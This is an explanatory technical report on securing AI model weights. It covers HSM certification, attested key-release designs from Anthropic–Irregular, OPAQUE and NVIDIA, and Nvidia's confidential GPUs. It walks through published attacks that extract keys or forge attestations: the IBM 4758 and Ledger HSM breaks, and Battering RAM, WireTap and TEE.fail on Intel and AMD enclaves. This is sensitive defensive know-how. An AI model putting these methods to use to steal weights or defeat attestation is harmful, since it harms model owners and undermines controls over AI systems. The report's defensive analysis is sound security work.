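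A hardware security module has to erase its keys before an attacker drilling into it can reach them. Designers therefore tend to keep a single master key in the memory that the tamper-response circuit erases, and to encrypt all the other keys under it. Once those few bytes are erased, nobody can read the other keys.

Cheaper enclosures only show afterwards that someone has opened them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes accelerators that can prove how their owners use them, and considers this evidence of tampering sufficient for some inspections. It would not be sufficient for model weights, because a broken seal reveals the theft only after the thief has a copy.

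The enclosure would also be useless if the HSM released its keys on request. Software on the server therefore refers to a key by a number, called a handle, and sends the HSM a command to sign or decrypt data with that key. PKCS #11, a widely used standard for these commands, lets an application mark a key as non-extractable. But HSMs break down and their owners need backups, so most models can also export keys in encrypted form. Although the command set is restricted, Bedrune and Campana count about 70 functions in PKCS #11 and 250 cryptographic mechanisms that the functions can use.

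### What a FIPS 140-3 laboratory tests

FIPS 140-3, the American standard for cryptographic modules, dates from 2019 and adopts the requirements of the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and the American standards institute NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issue the certificates. NIST planned to move certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list in September 2026.

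The standard has four levels, which differ most visibly in their physical requirements.

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque cover, and seals or coatings that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating that an intruder would probably destroy the module by removing; erasure of unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door |
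| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any side and erases the keys; sensors for abnormal voltage and temperature; protection against fault injection |

At Level 3, testers try to remove or penetrate the enclosure and check whether this badly damages the module. They also open any door or removable cover and check that this erases the keys. The module must either have sensors for abnormal voltage and temperature or pass tests under those conditions. A Level 3 module made of solid resin with no door does not have to detect drilling, but a Level 4 module does, and testers try to cut, drill, grind and dissolve their way in. Level 4 is therefore the closest existing equivalent to the "Security Level 6" enclosure that RAND recommended.

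FIPS testing is conformance testing, in which a laboratory works through a fixed list of requirements and the tests prescribed for each. To check an encryption function, for instance, it supplies inputs and compares the outputs with the correct answers. Two competent laboratories should reach the same verdict, but they don't have to look for attacks that the list omits.

Side-channel attacks illustrate this drawback. FIPS 140-3 has a section on them, but NIST had approved no test measures for that section when it issued the supporting documents, so a module could pass without anyone measuring its power use. A timing leak like EUCLEAK, which affected the YubiHSM 2, could therefore go undetected during validation. Buyers still rely heavily on FIPS certificates. The draft SL5 standard, for example, calls for FIPS-validated network encryptors.

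### The European profile for HSMs

The European standard EN 419221-5 is a Common Criteria protection profile for HSMs used by companies that provide electronic signatures and similar trust services. It requires EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, so evaluators devise their own attacks, as they do for a smartcard chip. The SOG-IS agreement places HSMs in its "hardware devices with security boxes" domain, and that domain has its own scoring document.

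The profile also assumes that the HSM is in a protected environment. Its operator must limit physical access to authorised people, prevent theft, and inspect the module for tampering, including attempts to measure side channels. Evaluators do not test these assumptions. An AVA_VAN.5 certificate for an HSM therefore gives less assurance against an attacker with a laboratory and unlimited time than the same rating does for a bank card.

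The assumption is sensible for a signature company, which owns the HSM and could lose its business if a key leaked. Some plans for protecting model weights may put the HSM in a building that belongs to the party it is supposed to keep out, and the assumption would be wrong there.

### The IBM 4758 and its permitted commands

The IBM 4758, a card that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs, was the first product to reach Level 4 of FIPS 140-1, the original version of the standard. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge showed that an insider could extract its keys without touching the enclosure, using only commands that the card's banking software permitted.

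The software let bank staff enter a key in several parts, so that no employee knew the whole key. An insider with permission to combine the parts could enter many variations of one part and create thousands of related keys inside the card. The insider then had the card encrypt the same known text under each key.

These keys belonged to DES, an old encryption standard with 56-bit keys. Finding a particular DES key takes up to 2⁵⁶ trials, but the insider needed to find only one of the thousands of keys and could compare each trial with all the encrypted texts at once. With 2¹⁴ (16,384) related keys, the search takes about 2⁵⁶ ÷ 2¹⁴ = 2⁴² trials. The insider then used further permitted commands to turn the discovered key into one for exporting other keys. The card output its remaining keys encrypted under a key that the insider already knew.

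According to Bond and Clayton, the attack required about 20 minutes of access to the card, a $995 circuit board and two days of calculation. IBM corrected the software in early 2002.

The FIPS certificate was still accurate, because it covered the card's hardware and start-up code but not the banking software. Even a conformance test of that software might have found nothing wrong, since each command worked as described. To find the flaw, an evaluator would have had to ask what a dishonest employee could achieve by combining commands.

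### Ledger's attack through the software interface

In 2019, a team at Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, broke a certified HSM by exploiting ordinary programming errors. The HSM was a card validated at FIPS 140-2 Level 3, with its components under epoxy. The team assumed that the attacker controlled the server that held the card but had no password for the card.

Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) explains the method. The manufacturer let customers load their own modules onto the card, and the team used this feature to inspect its software. The card ran a version of Linux from 2009 with very little hardening against exploits. The main process, which handled messages from outside, ran with full privileges.

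The team then wrote a program to send the card large numbers of slightly corrupted commands, a technique called fuzzing. The fuzzing exposed about 14 memory errors, one of which let them run their own code on the card without logging in. With this code they altered the password check, logged in as administrator and copied the card's entire storage. The card had encrypted its stored keys, but under a single master key that any code running on the card could obtain.

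A separate error let the team install altered firmware. The card checked the signature on new firmware against a certificate but did not check that the certificate was the manufacturer's. The altered firmware contained a backdoor that survived later updates and made the random number generator predictable, which would let an attacker work out every key the HSM generated afterwards.

Ledger did not name the manufacturer, which fixed the errors in an update. Thales/Gemalto had disclosed working with Ledger, according to *Entrust response to SSTIC HSM security vulnerability* (Surdhar, 2019), a statement for customers of another HSM maker. Bedrune and Campana warn in their slides that an attacker could reinstall old firmware and exploit the errors again. A week after the first public talk, CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer emergency team, pointed out in a memo, *A Hardware Security Module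 is found not immune to hacking* (2019), that cloud providers also rely on HSMs.

The two attacks do not show how common such flaws are. According to Ledger, outsiders seldom examine HSMs because they are expensive and kept in secure locations, so the small number of published attacks is weak evidence that flaws are rare. A Common Criteria evaluation with access to the source code would have had a better chance of finding the memory errors than a conformance test. It might still not have found them all, since Common Criteria evaluations missed the EUCLEAK flaw.

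### Why the HSM holds the key and not the model

The card that Ledger attacked had at most 64 megabytes of flash memory for its software and keys. Storing a terabyte of weights would take more than 15,000 such cards, and none of them could run the model.

RAND's proposed HSM that performs inference would be a new kind of machine rather than a larger version of existing HSMs, because it would need to shed far more heat as well as hold more memory. A PCI Express slot, which holds an HSM card, supplies up to 75 watts, while a single Nvidia H100 accelerator can draw 700. A model with a trillion weights needs several accelerators with fast connections between them, and sealing this hardware in resin and mesh would make it very hard to cool or repair.

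An ordinary HSM can still protect the weights in storage through envelope encryption. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, encrypts the data key with a second key that never leaves the HSM, and can store both results anywhere. To load the model, a server sends the HSM only the encrypted data key, which is a few dozen bytes long, so the terabyte of weights never passes through the HSM.

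The data key, however, has to leave the HSM because the server needs it to decrypt the weights. Anyone who gets both the data key and the encrypted file can decrypt the weights too, so the HSM's protection is only as strong as its rules for releasing the data key.

### Attested release in the Anthropic–Irregular design

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out such rules. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular. The design involves a model owner, a service provider that runs the servers, and a data owner who sends questions. Each treats the other two as possible attackers.

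The design keeps the key in a key management system (KMS), a service that stores keys and uses them on request. It does not require an HSM, though cloud companies commonly run such services on HSMs.

| Step | What happens | Whom the model owner has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | The model owner encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage | Its own staff and the machines that handle the unencrypted weights |
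| Building the loader | Developers build the program that will load and run the model, and record its hash | The authors of the program and its libraries, and whoever controls the build machines |
| Attestation | The service provider starts the loader in an enclave, and the hardware signs a statement containing the loader's hash and a fresh public key | The hardware maker; in some clouds also the provider, whose own system signs the statement |
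| Key release | The KMS checks the statement, encrypts the data key with the enclave's public key and sends it | The operator of the KMS and everyone who can change its policy |
| Decryption | The loader decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the model on the accelerator | The loader's code, and the makers of the processor and the accelerator |

The service provider can still copy the encrypted weights from storage or refuse to start the enclave. A thief might keep the encrypted file for years, hoping the key will leak or somebody will break the cipher. The file's size also complicates encryption. AES-GCM, a common encryption method, allows about 69 gigabytes per message, so encrypting a terabyte under one key takes at least 15 messages. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights are more likely than most data to exceed a cipher's safe limits.

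The loader contains no secrets and works with different models, so everyone involved can see its source code. If the service provider builds the loader, however, the model owner cannot be sure that it lacks a hidden function for copying weights. A reproducible build solves this problem because the model owner can compile the same source code and check that the result is identical. Both parties must still be able to spot a flaw in the code.

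At the last step, some accelerators can fetch the key and decrypt the weights themselves. In other systems, an enclave on the main processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, so the model owner has to trust two enclaves and the channel between them.

### What happens when the attestation is false

An attacker who forges the statement receives the data key and can decrypt the weights on any computer. An HSM behind the KMS would not prevent this. It would process the request as valid, and the log would show an ordinary release.

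Attackers can forge a statement by stealing a signing key from a genuine processor, as researchers did with Intel server processors in 2025. If the KMS software checks signatures incorrectly, it may also accept a malicious loader without any attack on the hardware. Attackers may even succeed with a genuine statement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attackers who start an old version of the loader with a known flaw, which the KMS still accepts because nobody has removed its hash from the policy. They then exploit the flaw to steal the weight key.

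The model owner can modestly limit the damage by logging every release and keeping the KMS offline except when a server needs to load the model. A request at any other time would then fail. The owner could also accept statements only from listed machines, which would make a key stolen from any other processor useless. These measures would not stop the operator of a listed machine who extracts its signing key and waits for a scheduled restart.

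### Where to keep the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the KMS.

| Place | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | Often has built-in support for checking enclaves | The provider, or a thief with the model owner's administrator account, can change the policy |
| A machine belonging to the model owner | The cloud provider cannot change the policy | The model owner has to build a secure key service and check attestations correctly |
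| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves the enclave | Some enclaves have nowhere to store a key permanently |

The cloud service is the most convenient option, but it is vulnerable to an attack like the one on the IBM 4758. A thief with the administrator's account can use legitimate commands to edit the policy so that it allows decryption from an ordinary computer, without an enclave, and then request decryption.

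For SL4, RAND requires that the enclave generate the key and that the key never leave it, which effectively means the KMS must be inside the enclave. An ordinary HSM then has no role in releasing the key, and the key's security depends entirely on an enclave that has had much less physical testing than a certified HSM.

On a machine belonging to the model owner, an HSM is the obvious place for the key, but the key's security depends heavily on where the attestation check runs. If an ordinary server checks the attestation statement and then tells the HSM to release the key, an attacker who controls that server can skip the check. Ledger assumed this kind of attacker. Running the check inside the HSM would be safer, but it would require custom code that the HSM's certificate would normally not cover, just as IBM's certificate did not cover the banking software.

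### Implementations in 2026

OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published an open specification for key release in September 2026. Under its Weight Custody Manifest, the model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key service, both sign a policy that identifies the weights and lists the approved software and hardware evidence. The service then releases the key much as the KMS does in the Anthropic–Irregular design. The program that receives the key must regularly renew its permission. If it doesn't, it must stop serving and erase the key.

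OPAQUE told Help Net Security that it had run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers (*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, 2026). The public demonstration, however, runs on an ordinary computer with invented attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying 91 tests check the protocol's logic but not the cryptographic verification of GPUs.

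OPAQUE's Imran Siddique acknowledges these limits in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The specification has not reached version 1.0, and he describes the 91 passes as a self-test, not independent certification. An approved hash identifies a program but does not show that it is safe, so a program with an approved function for exporting weights could still export them. The reference software also cannot guarantee that a production server erases the key from memory. According to Help Net Security, a valid signature does not show whether an attacker has already extracted the signing key, and OPAQUE cites published research on such attacks but does not claim to have solved the problem.

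Renewal is useful against a customer whose contract has ended but does little against a thief, who can copy the key or the decrypted weights and use them without asking for permission again.

NVIDIA has published a similar reference architecture for running proprietary models on a customer's servers. Its *Required Capabilities* calls for fresh evidence from both the processor and the GPU, and forbids releasing the weight key if anything fails to match. *Confidential AI Solutions*, a sales page that gives no test results, names Dell and SpaceXAI among the companies that use NVIDIA's technology to protect weights. In a version for software containers, the check before the weight key is released proves only that someone with an accepted key signed the evidence, though NVIDIA claims that the hardware "mathematically proves the enclave is secure."

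The location of the key service is a more practical concern. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider loads its keys and release policy into an "on-prem" KMS. This presumably means on the customer's premises, since the architecture is meant to bring the model to the customer's data. NVIDIA says the model provider controls the keys and the design protects the model from the platform's operator. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that such assurances fail if another party hosts the KMS and only software enforces the policy.

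A model provider in this position would have good reason to demand an HSM that has a Level 4 enclosure and runs the attestation check itself. A certificate under EN 419221-5 would be a poor substitute, because that profile relies on the HSM's operator to keep attackers away, and the operator may be the attacker in this case.

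## Server processor enclaves and the memory-bus attacks of 2025

Safely releasing the key to a model's weights depends on signed statements from server processors. In 2025, researchers used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract the keys that sign those statements from Intel servers. They exploited a weakness in how the processors encrypt memory that Intel had described publicly four years earlier.

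### How SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP isolate memory

Intel sells two kinds of enclave for servers. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects part of a single application. Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP. All three treat the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines, as possible attackers.

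Inside the processor, data is unencrypted and access rules keep other software away from it. The processor encrypts the data before sending it to the memory modules. In *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, an Intel paper first published in 2021, Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) explain that SGX encrypts all enclaves with the same key and does not use encryption to separate them from one another.

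TDX uses separate keys for different virtual machines. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), a trusted Intel component, the TDX Module, controls these keys because the hypervisor might be hostile. The processor also marks each 64-byte line of protected memory. If ordinary software tries to read such a line, it receives a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext, according to Intel's technical paper on memory protection (2026). SEV-SNP keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and the processor blocks the hypervisor from writing to a protected machine's pages.

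These rules control what software can do through the processor, but not what a device attached to the wires between the processor and its memory modules can do. Only encryption protects the data on those wires.

### How an attestation key traces back to Intel or AMD

Each Intel processor has a secret number in its fuses, the Provisioning Root Key, and Intel keeps a copy. The processor derives a signing key, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), from this number. Intel derives the same key from its copy and publishes a certificate for it.

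An Intel enclave on the server uses the PCK to certify a separate attestation key, and a second Intel enclave uses that key to sign the statements that customers check. A customer's server can follow the signatures from the statement to the attestation key, then to the PCK, and finally to Intel. According to Johnson and colleagues, most cloud companies download the PCK certificates in bulk, so their servers do not have to contact Intel during attestation. During setup, servers with several processors generate shared root keys and register the keys with Intel.

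A smartcard chip keeps its signing key on the chip. An Intel processor derives its Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) from secrets stored in its fuses, but the enclave that signs with the key is a program, and some of that program's data passes through ordinary memory modules. The key's secrecy therefore depends partly on memory encryption.

On AMD servers, a small security processor inside the main chip handles attestation. It derives its signing key, the VCEK, from the firmware version and a secret seed in the fuses, so a firmware update produces a new key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted this seed from EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. The attack exploits a flaw in firmware decryption to run its own code on the security processor, then exploits weak access control in the fuse controller to read the seed. An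 update would presumably not restore trust in a chip whose seed has leaked, because the attacker could calculate the new key too.

### Why large enclaves lost replay protection

The first version of SGX, for personal computers, had stronger memory protection. The processor's memory encryption engine kept a counter and an authentication tag for each line of memory, according to slides by Gueron, who designed it at Intel (*Memory Encryption Engine*, 2016). The encryption changed with every write, so the same data produced a different ciphertext each time. If an attacker put back an old ciphertext, the tag no longer matched the counter. The engine then discarded the data and locked the memory until the computer restarted.

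The counters also needed protection, but storage inside the processor is expensive, so Intel arranged them in a tree. Counters in ordinary memory protected the data, higher-level counters protected those counters, and only the top level had to be inside the processor.

Each additional level multiplied the amount of protected memory by eight, but the processor might have to fetch an entry from every level to read one line of data. Intel wanted to raise the limit 2,048-fold, from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. That would have taken four more levels, because three would raise it only 512-fold. The tree would also have taken up a lot of memory.

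Intel removed the tree from its larger servers and switched to a simpler method, AES-XTS. According to Intel's support site, third-generation Xeon processors can protect 512 gigabytes each, or a terabyte in a server with two. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up about a terabyte, so the tree's overhead was too high at roughly the memory size that large models need.

AES-XTS encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes. In slightly simplified form, the ciphertext *c* of a block *p* at address *a* is

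*T* = AES(*K*₂, *a*)

*c* = AES(*K*₁, *p* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*,

where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are secret keys and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. *T* differs between addresses, so the same data looks different in different places. But nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next. The same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the keys change, and for this reason cryptographers call the method deterministic.

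Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at a fixed address. An observer who has seen both ciphertexts and worked out which is which can read every later answer without breaking AES. Intel calls this building a dictionary, with a separate one for each 16-byte block. Programs can add random data to a block, but Intel warns that doing this once only makes the dictionary larger. Adding fresh random data on every write protects better but takes more storage.

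An attacker who can write to the memory modules can also replace current ciphertext with an older copy. Without the counters, the processor cannot tell the two apart, so it decrypts whichever it receives.

AMD's memory encryption is also deterministic. Wilke, in a doctoral thesis at the University of Lübeck, showed that an attacker can learn about the data just by watching when ciphertexts change. Johnson and colleagues had listed the same limits for Intel's new method, which offers no integrity or replay protection against hardware attacks and keeps data confidential only from an attacker who sees the ciphertext once. Intel's decision was defensible for a company worried mainly about hostile software, but the attacks of 2025 showed how cheaply someone with the hardware could exploit it.

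### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board between the server and one of its memory modules.

| Attack | Memory type | Products affected | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | SGX on third-generation Xeon; SEV-SNP | Under $50 | Read and changed SGX enclave memory; falsified SEV-SNP attestation |
| WireTap | DDR4 | SGX on third-generation Xeon | Under $1,000 | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
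| TEE.fail | DDR5 | SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted a PCK and forged SGX and TDX statements; extracted signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so that an attacker can copy or replace ciphertext while bypassing the processor's access rules. The KU Leuven team had helped develop a similar attack in 2024, BadRAM, which made a memory module appear larger than it was. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, including checks for duplicate addresses when the server starts. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, Battering RAM creates the duplicates only after these checks finish.

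Intel had partly foreseen the problem. Johnson and colleagues wrote that no hardware could detect, while the server was running, that two protected addresses mapped to the same memory location, so firmware had to check at start-up. SGX's single key probably made the attack worse. If an attacker's enclave takes over an address that another enclave used earlier, the processor can decrypt that enclave's old ciphertext for the attacker.

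WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, observes memory-bus traffic without altering it. It builds a dictionary by comparing ciphertexts, as Intel explains in its response, and recovers the key that signs SGX attestations. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the team built its interposer from second-hand electronics.

The same group then extended the method to DDR5, the faster memory in current servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues say that earlier work put the cost of observing memory traffic at around $170,000, citing a 2020 attack called Membuster. That attack, described by Lee, Jung and colleagues in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, revealed which addresses an enclave accessed but did not decrypt the data. Chuang and colleagues kept the cost below $1,000 by using outdated measuring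 equipment not intended for this purpose.

The researchers' equipment could observe only one of the server's memory channels, so they used control of the operating system to move the relevant data to that channel and to run the enclave in small steps. An outsider would find it hard to get both physical access and control of the operating system, but a server's operator has both.

The team recovered the PCK while the enclave was making an ECDSA signature. As in EUCLEAK, they aimed to learn the secret nonce *k*. To multiply a curve point by *k* quickly, a program prepares a table of the point's multiples and processes *k* a few bits at a time. With four bits at a time, for example, a 256-bit nonce requires 64 lookups in a table of 16 entries. The team built a dictionary of ciphertexts for the table and matched each lookup to an entry, which revealed those bits of *k*. One signature was enough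 to calculate the private key.

Making every ECDSA signature take the same time, which programmers often do to prevent timing attacks, does not help here because the ciphertexts still reveal which values are equal. Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from constant-time code in a virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, which hide ciphertexts from the hypervisor but not from a device on the memory bus.

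With the PCK, the team could certify its own attestation keys and sign any statement it liked. The server they took the key from had the status "UpToDate", so a customer had no reason to reject the statements. They tested the consequences on real services:

- In BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, a dishonest operator could extract secret settings and trade ahead of users without detection.
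- Applications that used the dstack software accepted forged TDX statements. The team also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as its own.
- In Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, they did not need the PCK. They extracted a private key directly from the application's enclave and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network.

A server that releases weight keys to any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor would have accepted the same forged statements. An attacker could therefore have bought a server with the right processor and extracted that processor's PCK at home.

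### HyperTheft and the weights themselves

An earlier attack, HyperTheft, extracted model weights through ciphertext side channels in 2024, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. A thief may therefore not need an attestation key or a weight key.

An attacker using a dictionary would still find weights harder to read than a key in use. A 16-byte block holds 16 one-byte weights with 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, far too many to list. The weights also stay the same while the model runs, so each block has only one ciphertext to observe until someone reloads it. The model's intermediate results are a more promising target because they change with every input and depend on the weights.

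Recovering a trillion weights this way would require an enormous number of observations, and most of a large model's computation runs on accelerators rather than on the server's main processor. For a frontier model, stealing the weight key seems much easier. But an active attack like Battering RAM can read SGX memory as plaintext, so if the enclave holds decrypted weights, the attacker doesn't need to infer them.

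### Why Intel and AMD exclude these attacks

Intel and AMD both replied that the protection they promise does not cover such attacks. Intel pointed to its 2021 paper and did not plan to give WireTap or Battering RAM an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the company said the newer attack did not change its position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no mitigations, because the published threat model for SEV-SNP excludes physical attacks.

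SEV-SNP's threat model excludes advanced physical attacks. According to AMD slides by Singh, SEV-SNP should still protect against "offline" attacks, such as reading a memory module after the server is switched off. Encryption works well against these attacks because the attacker gets only one copy of the ciphertext.

AMD has also been more flexible than its policy suggests. It gave BadRAM a catalogue entry and a severity score of 5.3 out of 10, although that attack can involve physical access. In December 2025, it released fixes for a different physical attack that could run code on its security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes them as additional protection against an attack outside the threat model. The seed extraction on EPYC Milan is harder to exclude from the threat model because it needs only software.

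The best argument for the exclusion is that data centres have guards. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says that a random attacker cannot walk into a Google data centre and attach a device to the memory, and that relying on physical security is reasonable for most purposes. But it also says that TEE.fail takes 15 minutes, so even a short visit by an insider might be enough. KU Leuven lists maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes for an attack, and says that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

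The exclusion conflicts with the main reason for buying an enclave. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the technology is supposed to separate whoever runs the chip from whoever secures it. A customer who has to rely on the operator's guards is trusting the operator again, at least to prevent physical attacks. That may be acceptable to an AI developer that runs its own data centre, but less so to one that rents servers abroad or installs its model on a customer's premises.

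Guards at one site also do nothing to protect processors elsewhere. If a key service accepts statements from any genuine processor, it is only as secure as the least secure location in the world that has one. Intel therefore suggests that platform owners identify the certificates of the machines they control. Chuang and colleagues recommend a list of approved processors in known, secure locations, and several blockchain projects were adopting this or a similar check. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes evidence that a virtual machine is running in a known data centre, while *TEE Anchor* (2026) has organisations vouch for machines. These measures are sensible for model weights, because a developer normally knows which servers should run its model, but they do not stop an insider at an approved site.

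Changes to the hardware have been slower. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not update the memory encryption of existing processors. Fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors have an optional mode that adds a short authentication code to each line of memory, which Intel says helps against attacks like Battering RAM. However, Intel's 2026 table lists only partial confidentiality and no protection against physical replay for this mode. The mode should do little against TEE.fail, which reads ciphertext without changing it.

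*TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026, calls waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic. AMD lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" for its EPYC 9006 processors, along with the Caliptra root of trust, but does not specify in that listing which attacks it means. A buyer concerned about the memory bus would need to know whether the memory encryption is still deterministic.

Neither company cites a Common Criteria or GlobalPlatform certificate in its replies to the three attacks, though a server enclave could still have one. Even a certificate might not show that an enclave resists such attacks, because its security target could exclude physical attacks, as the companies do.

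### An illustrative smartcard score for TEE.fail

The smartcard scoring table gives a rough idea of what would happen if evaluators did include the attack. The scores below are illustrative, not official, and assume the attacker owns a server and controls its operating system. One estimate uses moderate assumptions about time and skill, and the other uses assumptions that favor the processor.

| Factor | Moderate: identification / exploitation | Generous: identification / exploitation |
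|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over a month 5 / under a day 3 | Over four months 6 / under a week 4 |
| Expertise | Expert 5 / proficient 2 | Multiple expert 7 / expert 4 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0 / 0 | Public 0 / 0 |
| Access to samples | Under 10 0 / 0 | Under 10 0 / 0 |
| Equipment | Standard 1 / 2 | Standard 1 / 2 |
| Open samples | Not needed 0 | Not needed 0 |
| Total | 11 + 7 = 18 | 14 + 10 = 24 |

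A score of 18 falls in the basic band and 24 in the enhanced-basic band. Both are well below the 31 points that AVA_VAN.5 requires. The generous estimate of 24 is based on the same assumptions about time and skill as the upper estimate of 28 for EUCLEAK, and the four-point difference comes entirely from TEE.fail's cheaper equipment.

The fall in equipment cost from $170,000 to under $1,000 does not change the result. Equipment worth $170,000 would count as specialised and raise the totals to 22 and 28, but the processor would still have failed.

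Time and expertise in the exploitation phase affect the score much more. With standard equipment, public information and fewer than ten samples, the attack could reach a score of 31 only if repeating it took more than four months and required experts in several fields. That is hard to reconcile with a published attack time of 15 minutes, even allowing for preparation. Secret design information could also raise the score, but Chuang and colleagues did not need any.

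The moderate total could easily be too high. The months spent inventing the attack would stop counting once certification bodies considered it mature. If a key server accepts any genuine processor, one stolen PCK is enough until Intel revokes it, and a second attacker given a copy would have almost nothing left to do. Evaluators who treated the PCK like a shared master key would give no points for exploitation, and the totals would fall to 11 and 14, too low for any rating.

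The smartcard table gives no points for getting past guards, and the points for access in the general Common Criteria method are not interchangeable with its own. Evaluators could reasonably give a guarded data centre a higher score only if the key server accepted statements solely from listed machines at guarded sites, because an attacker could otherwise buy a server and attack it elsewhere.

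## Nvidia's confidential-computing GPUs

A server enclave can receive the weight key and decrypt the weights, but most of a large model's calculations run on accelerators such as GPUs. The server's administrators can read the memory of an ordinary Nvidia GPU. The H100, part of Nvidia's Hopper generation, was the first commercial GPU with a trusted execution environment meant to prevent this. The next generation, Blackwell, also has one.

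The idea came from copy protection for films. Earlier Nvidia GPUs could reserve a region of memory for decrypted video, and only the display hardware could send data out of it. Nvidia extended the idea to calculations, so that programs can use the data in a protected region but cannot send it out unencrypted.

Nvidia has published only an outline of the design. Much of the detail comes from researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, who examined an H100 from the outside. They first described their results in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) and revised them in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026).

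### Starting the GPU and agreeing on keys

Besides the thousands of cores that do the calculations, the GPU contains several small control processors, which start one after another. The Foundation Security Processor starts first. Code fixed in the silicon checks its firmware, and on some boards a separate security chip checks it too. The Foundation Security Processor then checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU. The GPU System Processor starts the Secure Processor, which decrypts and verifies some of the incoming data.

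The GPU loads some of this firmware from the server's ordinary memory, where an attacker could alter it, but refuses to run an altered version. A valid signature does not show that the firmware is free of flaws or that Nvidia still considers it safe, so attestation has to cover those points.

Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU's fuses. The GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign a report with 64 measurement records. A verifier, which can run inside the protected virtual machine on the server's processor, checks that the certificates trace back to Nvidia and uses an Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any of them. It then compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each version of the firmware and driver. If these checks pass, the virtual machine can switch the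 GPU to a state in which it accepts programs.

The GPU's driver, which runs in the same virtual machine, also has to agree on encryption keys with the GPU. They use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which produces a shared secret over a connection that others can read. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret, 32 of which protect data copied between the virtual machine and the GPU.

### The path of the weights

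Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nvidia's white paper on the subject, describe how data reaches the GPU. For a set of weights, the path looks like this:

1. The virtual machine receives the weight key, decrypts the weights, and holds them in its private memory. The server's processor encrypts that memory.
2. The GPU cannot read the private memory. The virtual machine therefore encrypts the weights again, with a key it shares with the GPU, and puts them in a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that the GPU and the server's operator can both read.
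3. A copy engine in the GPU fetches the encrypted weights over PCI Express (PCIe), the connection between the processor and the GPU. It checks that nobody has changed them and decrypts them into the protected region, which can take up about 90% of the GPU's memory.
4. The GPU's cores read the plaintext weights from the protected region and do the model's multiplications. A firewall prevents the server's processor from reading the region.

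The encryption in steps 2 and 3 avoids the weakness that TEE.fail exploited in server memory. The virtual machine and the GPU both keep a counter that changes with every message, so encrypting the same data again gives a different ciphertext. The GPU also rejects a replayed message, because its counter has advanced. But in step 1, the weights and the keys shared with the GPU are in the server's main memory, under the processor's weaker encryption.

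### Plaintext in GPU memory

Confidential mode does not encrypt the GPU's own memory. Nvidia relies on access control alone because the memory chips are stacked inside the same sealed package as the GPU, leaving no socket where an attacker could insert a cheap interposer.

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over fast connections called NVLink. Whether that data is encrypted depends on the generation:

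| Mode | Processor to GPU | GPU to GPU (NVLink) | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one GPU | Encrypted | Not used | Plaintext |
| Hopper, eight GPUs ("Protected PCIe") | Encrypted | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| Blackwell, one GPU | Encrypted | Not used | Plaintext |
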